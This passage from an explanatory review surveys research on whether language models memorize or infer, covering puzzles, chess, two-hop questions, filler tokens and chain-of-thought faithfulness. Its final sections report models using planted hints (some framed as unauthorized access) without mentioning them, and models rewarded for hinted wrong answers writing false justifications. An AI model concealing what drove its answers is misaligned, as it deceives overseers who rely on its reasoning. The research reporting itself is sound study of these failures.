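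These results show that a model can both memorize and infer. They don't establish what the models learned. The project's summary page, *How to Measure Memorization in Reasoning Tasks*, leaves open whether the models had picked up shortcut rules that solve only some of the puzzles.

### Recognising an old problem in a new one

A model may also solve a new problem by recognizing it as a familiar one in a different form. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) calls this reduction. A function *f* turns an instance *x* of one problem into an instance *f*(*x*) of another that the model can already solve. Memorization is the special case *f*(*x*) = *x*, where the model has already seen the same instance.

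They began with the Muddy Children puzzle. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not their own, and their father announces that at least *q* of them are muddy. He then repeatedly asks whether they know if they are muddy. Suppose there are two children, one of them muddy, and *q* is 1. The muddy child sees a clean forehead and knows at once. The clean child can't tell at first, but works it out from the other's answer, because the muddy child could not have known right away if both were muddy. In every version where all the children see each other, a muddy child who sees *m* muddy foreheads finds out in round *m* − *q* + 2. Someone who knows this rule can answer without thinking through what each child knows.

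The "reduction ladder" has three rungs. The lowest is the classic muddy children puzzle. On the next, gymnasts replace the children and reaching an Olympic final replaces the mud. The model plays a named celebrity whose fame may suggest the wrong answer, such as the singer Lizzo, who is a finalist in the puzzle. On the highest rung, each gymnast knows the results of only some of the others, which the prompt lists in a grid of zeros and ones, and the announcement says "at most" instead of "at least". Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was correct 97.6 percent of the time on the lowest rung, 96.7 percent on the middle one and 66.8 percent on the highest. The researchers also read 100 of its chains of thought from each rung. The share that treated the task as a variant of a known puzzle fell from 62 percent on the lowest rung to 54 percent on the middle one and 15 percent on the highest.

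The highest rung changes several things at once. Gabay and colleagues separate two of them in another version of the experiment, which uses familiar and new stories, each with full and partial visibility. It asks only about the round in which a person can first work out the answer, because in later rounds a model could take the answer from earlier replies. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both wrong and missed answers.

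| Model | Familiar story, all visible | New story, all visible | Familiar story, partly visible | New story, partly visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

The three larger models did as well with a new story as with the familiar one, whereas earlier studies reported brittle behaviour. Partial visibility lowered performance sharply, even in the familiar story. GPT-5 did worse there than in the new stories, perhaps because the familiar one prompted the standard solution where it no longer applied. Five other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, stayed near chance on the classic puzzle. The prompt required the answer before any explanation, which may have put models that reason in their visible text at a disadvantage.

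The researchers contrast reduction with reasoning about what each person knows, but by the definitions used here, reduction is usually inference. To treat the gymnasts as muddy children, a model has to match the coach to the father and the finalists to the muddy children, then apply the rule to the numbers in the prompt. Its answer depends on each of those steps. The ladder measures how widely a model can apply the known procedure. Even the fall in performance on the highest rung is ambiguous, because a ten-by-ten grid is harder to keep track of for any solver, with or without knowledge of the muddy children puzzle.

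### Chess positions and television scripts

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model trained on, but chess databases record how often people have reached a position. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, used this to build three sets of 500 positions. The familiar positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. The intermediate ones result from ten random legal moves by each side and do not appear in the database. For the unfamiliar ones, the researchers placed both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. They asked each model for the best move and measured how much its move lost in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), counting an illegal move as a loss of 1,000.

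| Model, lowest reasoning setting | Measure | Familiar | Intermediate | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Illegal moves | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Average loss | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Illegal moves | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Average loss | 35 | 434 | 830 |

The loss alone would be weak evidence, since random positions may be harder to play. Even Leela Chess Zero, a specialised chess program that learned without human games, had an average loss of between 4 and 54 across the three sets. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely more on illegal moves, because the rules are the same in every position. Leela made no illegal moves. Legality is a good but imperfect control, because some positions take more checking, for example when the king is under attack. Format errors also inflate the figures for Claude, which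 gave 14.4 percent of its answers in invalid notation, nearly half of the moves the researchers counted as illegal. Gemini's rate of such errors was below half a percent, so its rise in illegal moves from 0.2 to 51.6 percent is more convincing.

More reasoning cut GPT-5's average loss per move from about 51 to 12 centipawns in familiar positions and from about 850 to 299 in unfamiliar ones. The researchers stress that the ratio of unfamiliar to familiar loss grew from 16 to 25, and they suggest that chains of thought mainly amplify memorization. That seems too strong, because reasoning cut the loss by roughly 550 centipawns per move in positions with very little to recall, which is hard to explain if it only improves recall.

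Stories raise a different difficulty, because a good reader is supposed to use some background knowledge. Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, gave models scenes from television series with the speakers' names removed and asked who was speaking. They then changed the characters' names throughout, for example from Sheldon to Jie Zhang. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.2 to 32.0 percent. This drop of 46.2 points (the abstract gives 45.2) was the largest in six kinds of task. On a test about the personalities of characters in novels, its accuracy fell only from 56 to 52 percent.

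The new names also made it harder for models to identify which work a passage came from, so the change did interfere with recognition. But a model that recognises Sheldon can use both the remembered script and a general idea of how he talks, and only reciting the script is copying. Jiang and Ferraro added short descriptions of the characters to restore the general idea, but these made little difference. This suggests that the models had relied more on the script, provided the descriptions were good enough.

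Three people also answered 100 questions before and after the change, and none marked a question as unsolvable. The paper's main text gives the largest change in a person's accuracy as 2.2 points, but its appendix lists changes of +0.9, −2.7 and −7.2. The 7.2-point drop was for the only participant who already knew the series. A result from three people proves little, but we would expect this drop if the new names also removed legitimate knowledge.

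### Larger versions of the same puzzle

Making a puzzle larger lengthens its solution without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond some size. Near that size they also began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

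When only perfect solutions count, a small, constant error rate can look like a sudden loss of ability. If a model makes each move correctly with probability *p*, it completes *T* moves with probability pᵀ. With *p* at 0.99, that is 73 percent for 31 moves, 8 percent for 255 moves (8 disks) and practically zero for 1,023. But a constant error rate does not fully explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

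*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, objected to the experiment itself. Another of the puzzles, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, yet the scoring counted those cases as failures. The objection is decisive for those cases but doesn't affect the smaller ones, and Claude already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models had rarely been trained on them. This part of their evidence bears most directly on memory, but they did not search the training text.

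Lawsen also argued that long Hanoi solutions run into output limits. At about ten tokens a move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows at most 12 disks. Most models failed before 9 disks, so the limit cannot be the cause of those failures. Lawsen's explanation is that the models cut their solutions short before reaching the limit, and some outputs did include a statement that the model would stop to avoid excessive length. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. This shows that the models could produce the general method, but it is poor evidence that they worked it out, because the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have copied.

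Later models still have trouble with long exact procedures without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a different task, with depths of up to 255. Accuracy was about 1 percent without tools, but when the models could write and run code, they solved 44 of 50 problems. Yet reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after the Apple researchers described the collapse, as Quanta Magazine notes. These results are compatible because an olympiad proof requires a few good ideas, while 255 dependent steps require almost perfect bookkeeping. A bookkeeping failure is weak evidence about whether a model copies.

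### Other reasons for a drop

A drop in accuracy is evidence of copying only if the change in details would not have hurt a model that reasons. Each of the other main explanations for a drop has its own control.

| Other explanation | Control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The changed problems are harder | Compare with unseen problems from the same generator | Xie and colleagues |
| Larger numbers cause slips in arithmetic | Let a computer do the sums | Długosz and colleagues |
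| Some changed problems are ambiguous or impossible | Check every answer with a solver | Gabay and colleagues |
| The answer has become too long to write out | Accept a program as the answer | Lawsen |
| The change removed useful knowledge | Put the knowledge back into the prompt | Jiang and Ferraro |

Difficulty is the hardest of these to control, because what a model finds hard depends partly on what it has seen. A solver's step count or people's scores can show that two problems are equally hard in general, but not that they would be equally hard for a particular model if it had trained on neither. The best solution is to generate many problems, randomly choose which ones to train on, and compare the model's accuracy on those with its accuracy on the rest. Only someone who controls the training can do this, which is why the Knights and Knaves results are more reliable than those from chess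 or television.

A finished commercial model's wrong answers can help show whether it is copying. A model that answers 380 to the 30-sheep problem has probably made an arithmetic mistake. One that answers 260 has given the old total, which it would be unlikely to reach by calculating from 30. Accuracy, centipawn loss and the score M do not distinguish between these errors, so researchers who want evidence of copying need to count separately how often models give the old answer.

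## Questions that join two facts, answered without written reasoning

Giving the old answer to a changed problem suggests that a model is copying. Two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, can provide evidence of inference, because under the right conditions a correct answer is hard to explain any other way. To answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model can recall that John Lennon performed the song and then that Lennon married Yoko Ono. The question doesn't mention Lennon, who is the bridge between the two facts, so a model that must reply without a chain of thought has to find the bridge internally.

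Many articles about "Imagine" also mention Ono, so a model trained on them may associate the title with her name and answer correctly without using Lennon as the intermediate step. The usual shortcut in two-hop questions is a direct link between the first item and the last, which the model learns because the two occur together in training text.

A model that doesn't know who performed "Imagine" can't show whether it can join facts, so researchers also ask about each fact separately. They then compute

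composition rate = two-hop questions answered correctly ÷ two-hop questions whose two facts the model knows.

A model that knows both facts behind each of 200 questions and answers 90 of them correctly has a success rate of 45 percent. The other 55 percent is its compositionality gap. The success rate includes correct answers reached by guessing or shortcuts, so it depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose.

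### Leaving out questions with a shortcut

Sohee Yang and colleagues designed a test in 2024 that excludes questions whose first and last items might have occurred together in training. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could skip the bridge, 1984, and still reach the correct answer, the United States, by associating an American actress with her country. The team also removed questions whose answers a model could easily guess. On the remaining questions, the best models had a composition rate of about 80 percent when the bridge was a country and about 5 percent when it was a year.

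The filter cannot be perfect, because developers of commercial models don't publish their training text. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) cites the difficulty of filtering at that scale as a reason for caution about natural facts. Missed shortcuts could explain some of the difference between countries and years, since countries are mentioned very often. The difference may also arise because texts often mention a country and then a further fact about it, such as its capital or currency, but do this less often with a year.

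### Invented facts

Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by teaching models made-up facts. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. No earlier text connects Russ with Showing, so a model asked for the birth city of Russ's spouse cannot have stored the answer.

They wrote 693 such chains. For 450 of them, the training data included both single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written reasoning, so that the models could learn the task. For the other 243, it included only the single facts. Each question came in 30 wordings. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, then asked the two-hop questions about the 243 chains. The models recalled the single facts and did well when they could write out the bridge. Without written reasoning, they did no better than chance. In the two open models, the correct city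 was no more probable than a city taken from a different question, so those models had not even partly learned to join the facts.

Other arrangements of the facts gave different results.

| Where the two facts came from | Two-hop accuracy without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| Both invented, in separate training documents | Chance |
| Both invented, in the same training document | Above chance |
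| Both invented, in the prompt | Above chance |
| One invented, one natural | About 20% |

The same-document result is weak evidence that the model is joining the two facts. Balesni and colleagues point out that a model that reads about Russ and Showing in one document can learn the shortcut of predicting one directly from the other.

The last row is much better evidence. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B invented facts that linked fictional people to real things, for example that one person's favourite programming language was Scala. They then asked who created that person's favourite language, so the model had to combine the new fact with one from its original training. It answered 20 percent of such questions correctly on average. It recalled over 99 percent of the invented facts but only about 65 percent of those from its original training, so even perfect joining would have given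 roughly 65 percent, and the model achieved about three-tenths of that. The team regards this as definitive evidence of latent reasoning. The result does establish that the ability exists, but it also shows that the ability is unreliable.

### Why two known facts may not join

A transformer's layers run in a fixed order. If a model identifies Lennon in layer 20 but stores the name of his spouse in layer 10, it identifies him too late to look up the spouse. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by training the first facts into early layers and the second facts into later ones, but the model still failed. If storage order had been the only obstacle, the model should have answered about half the questions correctly even without this intervention, because about half the pairs of facts would have been in the right order by chance.

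Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, studied this by estimating how much information a model has to store. Each person in their invented data had 17 relations to other people, such as a boss, and 4 other attributes, such as a birth city. This gives 21 single facts and 17 × 21 = 357 two-hop questions per person. A model could handle these questions in three ways.

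| What the model stores | Items per person | New two-hop questions it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Every two-hop answer separately | 357 | None |
| Every fact twice, in earlier and later layers | 42 | Those whose facts each had the same position in other training questions |
| Every fact once, for use in either position | 21 | All those whose facts it knows |

Only a model of the first kind copies its answers. Johnston and colleagues trained small transformers, with 250,000 to 15 million weights, and compared their performance with an earlier estimate that a transformer can store about two bits per weight. The results best fitted the models storing each fact twice, and the models' successes and failures on new questions were consistent with this. With written reasoning, storing each fact once seemed to be enough, because a model that writes down the bridge can read it back in at the first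 layer. However, the capacity estimate is indirect. Their models stored only about 1.6 bits per weight on single facts, and probes failed to find the bridge in the activations.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a looser requirement. They trained an eight-layer transformer on made-up symbols. It learned to answer new questions if the second fact had already been the second fact in other two-hop questions, but the first fact needed no such practice. Their explanation is that when a model learns a single fact, the lower layers look it up and the upper layers only pass on the result, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from a bridge. When they made the model run the same layers twice (a looped transformer), it could answer the questions it had failed.

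This would explain most of what Balesni and colleagues saw. The fact of who created Scala has probably followed another fact in ordinary training text, whereas Hay's birthplace had only appeared alone. The explanation would also fit the higher composition rate for countries. It fits Johnston and colleagues' stricter rule less well, because the invented first facts about favourite languages had never appeared in a two-hop question either.

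Looping does not always help. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained models to predict every token, as developers do with language models, and tested them on questions whose bridge appeared in no two-hop training example. Standard and looped transformers answered almost none correctly. The researchers then built a looped model that passes the bridge to the second round as a word. Two of three versions were almost perfect when trained only to predict answers, but with training on every token, accuracy rose and then fell.

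Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, ran a similar test in ordinary English with 100,000 invented people. Their models recalled single facts with 97 percent accuracy but answered almost no two-hop questions correctly. Adding two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text raised accuracy on questions about those people to as much as 76 percent. Accuracy on questions about everyone else stayed at 1 or 2 percent for all nine kinds of text the team tried.

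The 76 percent may not come from joining facts. Statements that named the bridge had no effect on their own. Statements that skipped the bridge and linked the person directly to the answer worked well, as one would expect if the model had learned those direct links. Karmim and colleagues also conclude that the added text created associations specific to each person, not a general ability to combine facts.

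Balesni and colleagues warn researchers about both spurious successes and spurious failures. The answer "Yoko Ono" is a spurious success if the model linked the song directly to her. The failure with Russ and Hay is a spurious failure if someone takes it to mean that models cannot join facts at all, because the models learned those facts in an unusual way. Invented facts are therefore best for ruling out copying when a model succeeds. When a model fails, natural facts are a better guide to what it can do, provided that their combination is unlikely to be in the training text.

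### Natural facts in unlikely combinations

Ryan Greenblatt built such a test in January 2026. One question is which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. A model can probably state both facts, but few writers have had any reason to connect Tesla with radon. Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common answer would score below 5 percent. He also avoided phrases that are practically names, such as "the 17th US president", which a model can convert to Andrew Johnson without a separate step.

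Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent of the two-hop questions and 34 percent of the three-hop questions correctly, while GPT-4, released in 2023, answered 9.7 and 3.9 percent. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance. Lack of knowledge explains few of the errors, at least for Claude Opus 4.5, which got 99.7 percent of the single facts right and 96.8 percent of the combined questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it did worse than its predecessor Claude Opus 4, which scored 31 percent on two-hop questions.

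Greenblatt also tried a question that Leo Gao had posed in 2023 as a challenge for future models: which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Euler died plus the number of faces on a cube? (Euler died at 76, so the answer is element 82, lead.) Gemini got it right 80 percent of the time but scored only 36 percent on a collection of similar questions, so this well-known example alone would have greatly overstated its ability. Greenblatt suggests that the model was lucky or that the question was easier than most, since the number of faces on a cube is small and familiar.

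The Gemini figures are less certain because users can't switch off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply so that the model would go straight to the answer, gave it 20 solved examples, and counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. The model could still have reasoned without the service reporting it, but Greenblatt put the chance of a serious overestimate from this at somewhat under 10 percent. The 20-token limit on replies left little room for reasoning, and Gemini did no better than chance on four-hop questions, where hidden reasoning should have raised its score above that. The unusual set-up could also have lowered Gemini's scores.

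### Extra tokens with no content

The 60 percent score also depends on adding the numbers from 1 to 300 to the prompt, between each question and the request for an answer. Researchers call such text filler tokens because it contains nothing about the problem.

| Model | Two-hop, no filler | Two-hop, filler | Three-hop, no filler | Three-hop, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
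| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

A discussion on Redwood Research's blog explains how filler can help. Attention carries the question to the filler positions, where the layers can process it, and then carries the results to the answer. Filler placed before the question should not help, because a token cannot draw on text that comes after it. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) confirmed this with open models. Filler gives a model room to do more work in parallel but does not allow a longer sequence of steps, because it adds no layers between the question and the answer.

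The gain from filler is some evidence against lookup. If a model had stored a link between Tesla and radon, it could retrieve the answer as soon as it had read the question, and counting to 300 should make little difference. The extra positions should help more if the model has to find 86 and then use it. This argument would be weaker if filler also helped models retrieve single facts that they find hard to recall. Opus 4.5's score of 99.7 percent on single facts leaves almost no room for a gain, so it can't be used to check this. A better control would use rarer facts that a model recalls about as often as it answers two-hop questions correctly.

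Brauer and colleagues provide more direct evidence. Adding dots after the question raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 61 to 70 percent on questions such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. On another task, the model had to add a given number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died. The researchers used activation patching to replace the activations at the dots with those from a question that had the same number but a different fact. With 100 dots, the model gave the other question's answer 13 percent of the time, and that answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates. The activations at the dots therefore carried information that influenced the answer, although they were evidently not its only source.

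When the task was to add two recalled values, researchers could often read both values from the model's activations even when it answered wrongly, but not the sum. In those cases, the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them. Other researchers have looked inside models for the intermediate fact that links the two steps, such as Texas in a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas.

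Filler can also affect a model in ways unrelated to extra computation. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, on four-digit multiplication, Fibonacci numbers used as filler raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy by 1.5 points, while lists of animals or fruits reduced it to nearly zero, apparently because they changed the kind of text the model predicted should come next. A gain could likewise come from a prompt that happens to suit the model. Greenblatt checked for this in an earlier experiment on competition mathematics, described in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*. Filler raised Opus 4.5's score from 45 to 51 percent, and removing the sentence that explained the filler, or calling the numbers a distraction, changed the result by less than a point.

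The benefit from filler seems to be new. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) states that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than without it, and leaves open whether larger models would benefit.

### Longer chains and newer models

Models join facts much more easily when the prompt supplies them. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) used chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and kept only those whose individual facts the model knew. With reasoning off, models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of the two-hop questions from memory. They answered all of them correctly when the prompt contained the facts, even though the researchers had replaced the real names with invented ones and mixed in 16 other chains. On questions with four or more hops, accuracy from memory was at most 12 percent.

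Detkov and colleagues excluded chains in which Wikidata directly links items that are not adjacent in the chain. This filter is weaker than the one Yang and colleagues used, because two items can occur together in an article without being linked in the database. For example, one question asks for the birth year of the director of *Jaws*, and many short biographies of Steven Spielberg would mention both the film and his birth year. The scores from memory may therefore reflect some shortcuts of this kind, which are impossible with invented names.

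Models with less training sometimes fail to join two facts even when both are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts containing three birth years, three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, and a question. No model reliably did better than guessing among the three years, even with 8 billion weights and a trillion tokens of training text. The best reached about 50 percent, and most of its advantage over guessing disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of unrelated text.

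OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can follow longer chains of facts from memory than earlier models. In September 2026, Subramani wrote 24 questions, asked each at least 20 times, and confirmed that OpenAI's service reported no reasoning tokens. In one group, the model had to name the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The questions identified the inventor as the person Belgrade's airport is named after, and each longer version replaced part of that description with another fact the model had to recall.

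| Where the question starts | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops and Sol two or three, and suggests that a looped design may be the reason. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' results, but Raschka, writing in the same month, treated reports about Astra's architecture as rumours.

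Broader tests suggest a similar jump. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured how long people need for tasks that a model completes half the time without written reasoning. That figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019, reaching about three minutes with GPT-5.5. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with much higher scores on tasks that require several steps in sequence, including chains of look-ups. Both figures partly reflect plain recall, because the tests include factual questions.

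Subramani's questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training, but it may have skipped some of the steps. Most surnames have between four and ten letters, which leaves only about seven likely elements, so guessing could explain much of Sol's 30 percent. Guessing cannot explain why Astra's scores differ between the four versions in the table. All four have the same answer, so a model that always guessed the same element would score the same on each.

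## Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

In the tests with two-hop questions, models had to answer immediately. When a model writes a chain of thought first, that text looks like a record of how it reached its answer. Whether the text is good evidence of that depends on three separate questions. The table applies these questions to a model that writes that Charleston has 80 sheep and Toulouse has 160, and then answers 260.

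| Question | Check in the sheep problem |
|---|---|
| Are the steps valid? | Redo the sums and confirm that each one uses the right quantities |
| Does the answer depend on the steps? | Change 80 to 70 in the text and see whether the model goes on to answer 230 |
| Do the steps mention what influenced the answer? | Add a note with a different total to the prompt and see whether a model that adopts this total mentions the note |

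Written steps can be correct without having produced the answer, since a model that has memorized the answer may still write them. The steps can also contain an error even when the model relied on them.

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it correctly describes the computation behind the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) divides faithfulness into causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. It does not require a chain to match the internal computation one to one, since an incomplete chain can still be informative.

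### Correct answers with invalid steps

Software can't easily check reasoning written in ordinary prose, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses iGSM, a collection of computer-generated arithmetic problems. The program that writes each problem also records which quantities a solution needs, which lets software check every step.

The team trained small models (124 million weights) on correct solutions to problems of up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, the models' answers were nearly always right and their steps nearly always valid. Accuracy fell to 58 percent at 23 operations, and on the hardest problems 31.6 percent of the correct answers came with invalid steps. In more than half of these faulty solutions, the arithmetic was correct and the only error was using the wrong quantities.

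Some of those correct answers may have been luck. iGSM reduces each answer to its remainder after division by 23, and a model that always answered zero would be right about 15 percent of the time. The checker also rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if the right one has the same value, so a rejected step can still lead to the right answer.

In a second experiment, the team trained models on problems paired with solutions to other problems. These models never wrote a valid step, yet they correctly answered 82 percent of problems of familiar length. They got nearly every problem of up to four operations right but only about 20 percent of those with fifteen. The problems were newly generated, so the models could not have stored the answers. They must have worked out the short ones internally while writing irrelevant text.

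Large models also write invalid steps on the way to correct answers. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for illogical steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. One problem is to find every *n* for which some positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried only one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed. It then wrote that it had examined the constraints carefully and concluded, correctly, that only *n* = 1 works.

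A remembered answer would explain such a jump. To test this, the team used problems from the 2024 competition, which took place after the models' training data ended. Their software flagged 17 answers, and a manual review confirmed 14 as illogical shortcuts. Memorization therefore can't explain every case. The models may have guessed from a familiar type of problem, or found a reason they did not write down.

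### Planted hints

Researchers need to know of an influence on the model's answer to test whether its chain of thought mentions it, so they add one. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say A. They then ask the question again with a hint that points to another option, say C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some hints were neutral, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors a certain option, or invented metadata that contained the answer. Others were statements that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer and could decide whether to use it.

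| Model | Mentioned the hint, all types | Mentioned it, unauthorized-access type |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 19% |

The percentages cover only cases where the model used the hint. A model that answers C because the hint gives C has copied, and in most of these cases a reader of the chain of thought would not have known. Chains that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omission.

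In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to choose these answers in over 99 percent of cases, but in most test settings they mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. They often wrote justifications for the wrong answer instead.

Anthropic points out that its questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down what it relies on. To encourage Claude to do this, Anthropic trained it on difficult mathematics and programming problems. Claude mentioned what it relied on more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28 percent on one test and 20 percent on another.

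### When an unmentioned hint acts through the text

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. The hint could change the written reasoning, which could then change the answer. In that case the answer depends on the written steps, even though they never mention the hint.

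To measure this, they used mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect into a part that passes through an intermediate stage and a part that does not. Here the intermediate stage is the chain of thought. Let *x* be the original question and *c* the chain that the model writes for it. Let *x*ₕ be the question with the hint, *c*ₕ the chain that the model writes for that, and *p* the probability of the hinted option. Averaged over many questions,

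direct effect = p(xₕ, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, cₕ) − p(x, c).

The direct effect is the change in the hinted option's probability from adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning. The indirect effect is the change from replacing the reasoning but leaving the hint out. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 0.10 with neither change, 0.30 with only the hint and 0.45 with only the new reasoning. The direct effect is then 0.20 and the indirect effect 0.35.

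With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the chains of thought did not mention the hint. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger varied by model and task. The direct effect was generally larger when metadata revealed the answer, and the indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was a pattern of black squares beside the correct options in solved examples.

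These results show that the text has some influence on the answer, but an indirect effect doesn't show that the model reasoned its way to the answer. Suppose the model adopts C from the hint and then writes an argument for C. Given this argument without the hint, the model will probably answer C again, especially if the argument names the option. The indirect effect would be large even though the original answer came from the hint.

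Zaman and Srivastava also checked whether models mention a hint when given more attempts. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses that followed the hint would mention it. With the professor hint, the chance was close to 0.9 after 16 attempts for Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, but stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. Extra attempts made little difference with the metadata and black-squares hints.

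The 0.9 is less reassuring than it seems, because a user normally sees one response, not 16. If each response independently had only a 10 percent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81 percent.

A weak point of all such experiments is that someone has to decide what counts as a mention. Zaman and Srivastava used a language model as the judge and checked its decisions against their own reading. Only 36 percent of the chains it marked as mentioning the hint actually mentioned it, and it marked only 31 percent of all the chains that did. When they repeated two of their other tests on chains that contained no words from the hint, their conclusions held.

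### Contradictory answers to ordinary questions

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for hidden influences in questions without hints. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions that compare the same two things in opposite orders, such as "Is A south of B?" and "Is B south of A?" A model that answers "no" to both must be wrong about one of them.

One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered "no". Asked the reverse, it wrote that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents and again answered "no". It answered "no" to the first question 99 percent of the time and to the second 63 percent of the time.

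The team asked each of 15 models every question ten times. They counted a pair of questions as unfaithful if accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean toward "yes" or "no" on questions of that type. The rate was 13.5 percent for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37 percent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 percent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

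When a model leans toward "no" on a certain type of question, it is completing a pattern, and it then produces an argument for that answer in its chain of thought. But a change in word order might also lead a model to recall different facts and so reach different answers. This could explain many of the unfaithful pairs, since 52 percent of them in the typical model involved inconsistent facts without a change of argument. It can't explain the 18 percent in which the model cited the same facts but argued differently.

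Ambiguous questions are another possible cause. Rates in earlier versions of the study ranged from 3.2 to 19.6 percent, and stricter filtering lowered them. The team estimates that about 2 percent of the remaining questions are still ambiguous, which is too few to explain GPT-4o-mini's rate but could explain all the flagged pairs in the models with the lowest rates.

### Deleting and corrupting the reasoning

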